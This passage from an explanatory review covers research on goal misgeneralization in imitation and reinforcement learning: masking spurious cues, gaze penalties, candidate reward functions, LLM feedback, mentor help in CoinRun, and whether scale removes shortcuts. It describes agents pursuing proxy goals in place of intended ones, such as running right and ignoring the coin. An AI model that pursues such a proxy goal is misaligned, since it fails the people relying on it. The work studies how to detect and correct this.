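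The adversary also has to be able to find or create levels that distinguish the two goals. When the training mix contained no such levels, the adversary succeeded only if it could create them by editing others, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that more capable systems will make better adversaries. This would partly offset the worry that Ngo and colleagues raise, since the ability that makes a wrong goal dangerous would also help expose it in training.

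### Hiding the cue

If the policy relies on an input it shouldn't use, one can remove that input, but it is difficult to identify. De Haan and colleagues searched for it with trial runs or questions to the expert. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires neither, but it does require control over how each demonstration starts.

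One test is CartPole, where a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. A coloured square in the corner of the image shows the expert's last action, much like the brake light. The experimenters start each run with the cart and pole in a random state. Then they check whether each feature of the first image varies with some part of the starting state that also varies with what the expert does in the next few steps. The pole's angle passes because it shows up in the image and affects how the expert pushes, but the square's colour fails because it doesn't depend on the random starting state. The algorithm masks any feature that fails for every part of the state and every action.

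Later in a run this check would be useless, because by then everything in the image shares a history. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough runs and under their assumptions, the algorithm never masks a feature that the expert used. One assumption is that the expert responds to the same features throughout a run.

On CartPole, the masked policy performed almost as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, some gap remained, probably because the network that compressed the images had mixed the cue with other features. The guarantee also means the method wouldn't fix the stalling in Codevilla and colleagues' cars, because the expert there did use the car's speed.

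*GABRIL* turns the cue down instead of removing it. Its researchers recorded where people looked while playing 15 Atari games, and added a penalty to the usual cloning loss:

*L* = *L*<sub>cloning</sub> + λ*L*<sub>gaze</sub>

The second term, weighted by λ, grows when the parts of the image that most activate the network differ from the parts the person was looking at. The method scored an average of 27.1% higher than plain cloning in versions of the games that showed the previous action on screen, and 13.0% higher in the ordinary games, so some of the benefit is unrelated to that cue. In a driving simulator, the gain was about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes.

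The method doesn't undo all the damage. In 11 of the 15 games, it scored lower with the indicator on screen than plain cloning did without it. The researchers also say it isn't designed for copying over time, where the cue is the policy's own recent behaviour rather than a place on the screen.

Masking can work whether the policy learned a cue rule or a wrong goal, as long as the cue can be separated from everything else. If Abdel Sadek and colleagues hid the dish from their mouse and retrained it, only the cheese would predict the reward. The mouse should then learn to go to the cheese, whether its goal had been the dish or it had only followed a rule to step toward it. In CoinRun, "the right-hand side" can't be masked because the agent needs to see that part of the level to cross it.

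### Keeping more than one reward in play

Another approach is to keep several candidate goals, since training leaves the goal ambiguous. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent on the usual levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared images from the new levels with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

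They used these candidates in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. For the other agent, a person looked at two pictures, each showing what one candidate rewarded, and picked the right one. This agent then trained on the chosen reward in levels with moved coins. They tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves right at random heights | 55.50% |
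| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

One bit of human feedback produced a sizeable gain, but the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. There is some evidence that it no longer followed a rule of always running right. In one level it turned back for a coin behind it, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

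Retraining on the better reward would replace a habit as well as it would a wrong goal, so the method depends less on which of these caused the failure than on whether the candidate rewards include the intended one. Averaging also requires that one policy can do reasonably well on both rewards. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard to know why it found the right pair here or whether it would elsewhere.

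A language model can also suggest what the agent might have learned. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) prompted GPT-4 with runs of a mouse that had trained with the cheese in or near the top right corner. In 80% of queries, the response included the point that the cheese and the location were indistinguishable. The researchers then let the mouse run in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, used GPT-4 to choose the better run in about 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on those choices.

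The mouse finished its training in the *original* mazes, using the new reward. It generalised better for seven of the ten cheese-region sizes tested, but did not improve when the cheese was always in the corner square. That makes sense, because a reward that penalises running to an empty corner has no effect if the corner is never empty.

### Asking for help

A policy could also hand over control when it is unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, supervised the first. The first agent asked it for an action whenever some measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold, such as when no action had a high probability.

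Help always improved the results, even when the agent rarely asked. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better because some requests came early enough to help. Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector that scores how unusual an input is compared with training. The detector did about as well as asking at random when applied to the agent's internal activity, and its requests showed no link to the coin's position.

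To see how much better the timing could be, they trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the supervisor. One received the game image and called the supervisor 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view, but never when there was none. The other received only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer. It called the supervisor less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), because it had learned to call near ledges, where coins often were. Both controllers did far better than any other method.

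Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state seems not to represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, since they examined only one layer, and Langosco and colleagues' agents were slightly more likely to touch a visible coin than an invisible one. Still, if the network barely represents the coin, moving it won't make the agent uncertain. Nor would moving it make a policy uncertain if that policy was confidently pursuing a proxy goal. Under either diagnosis, it is safer to decide whether to ask for help using something outside the policy, such as a detector that works from the raw image. Trinh and colleagues' detector barely beat the uncertainty measures, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

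### Does scale remove the problem?

These repairs take effort, but by one argument, larger networks and more data can't make them unnecessary, at least when the policy trains on a fixed set of recordings, because some relevant variables are hidden from the policy. Suppose the charger is under the lamp in 90% of office rooms but only 30% of warehouse rooms, and the policy can't tell which kind of building it is in. If three-quarters of the training rooms are in offices, its best single estimate of the probability that the charger is under the lamp is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. A million more rooms in the same proportions would leave the estimate at 0.75, which is far too high for a warehouse. Adding only warehouse rooms would lower the estimate but make it less accurate in offices.

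*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that cloning isn't guaranteed to match the expert when hidden variables confound the demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues conceded that unlimited data wouldn't help in this case.

One reply is that a large network might infer the hidden variable from other clues, such as ceiling height. The other is that a network fitting a large and varied dataset has to store a rule plus its exceptions, and a shortcut collects more exceptions as the data grows. At some point the true causal structure compresses the data better than the shortcut does, so training should drop the shortcut.

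Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. The network received as input whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light was on, and three random numbers. They measured how much more likely it was to brake for an obstacle without the light than for the light without an obstacle. Deeper networks learned more quickly to respond to the obstacle. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule would have solved the task.

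Yue and colleagues then trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to imitate people playing 3D video games, using up to about 7,000 hours of play. These networks saw both the screen and the player's past actions, so they could copy the actions and ignore the screen. To test for this, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the actions alone, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. A larger change means the network relies more on what it sees. This score generally rose with network size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, 30 million frames.

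That is good evidence that scale reduces copying in this setting. It is weaker evidence about spurious cues in general, because the score doesn't show which part of the image the network uses. A driver that braked for a light on the dashboard would score well, because the light is in the image. The score also kept rising after networks had begun to overfit, so a higher score doesn't always mean better generalisation. Neither experiment tests the hidden-variable argument. In the toy problem, the network can see the obstacle, which is all it needs.

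Larger robot policies have sometimes done worse. In Gerigk and colleagues' tests, π0.5 followed misleading camera angles and the much smaller SmolVLA did not, although SmolVLA seldom completed the right task either.

The compression argument applies only when the training data contains exceptions to the cue. In CoinRun, "run right" had no exceptions in the 100,000 training levels, and it would have had none in ten million levels of the same kind. Before collecting more data, it is worth counting how many existing examples separate the cue from the correct action and checking whether the new data would contain more of them.
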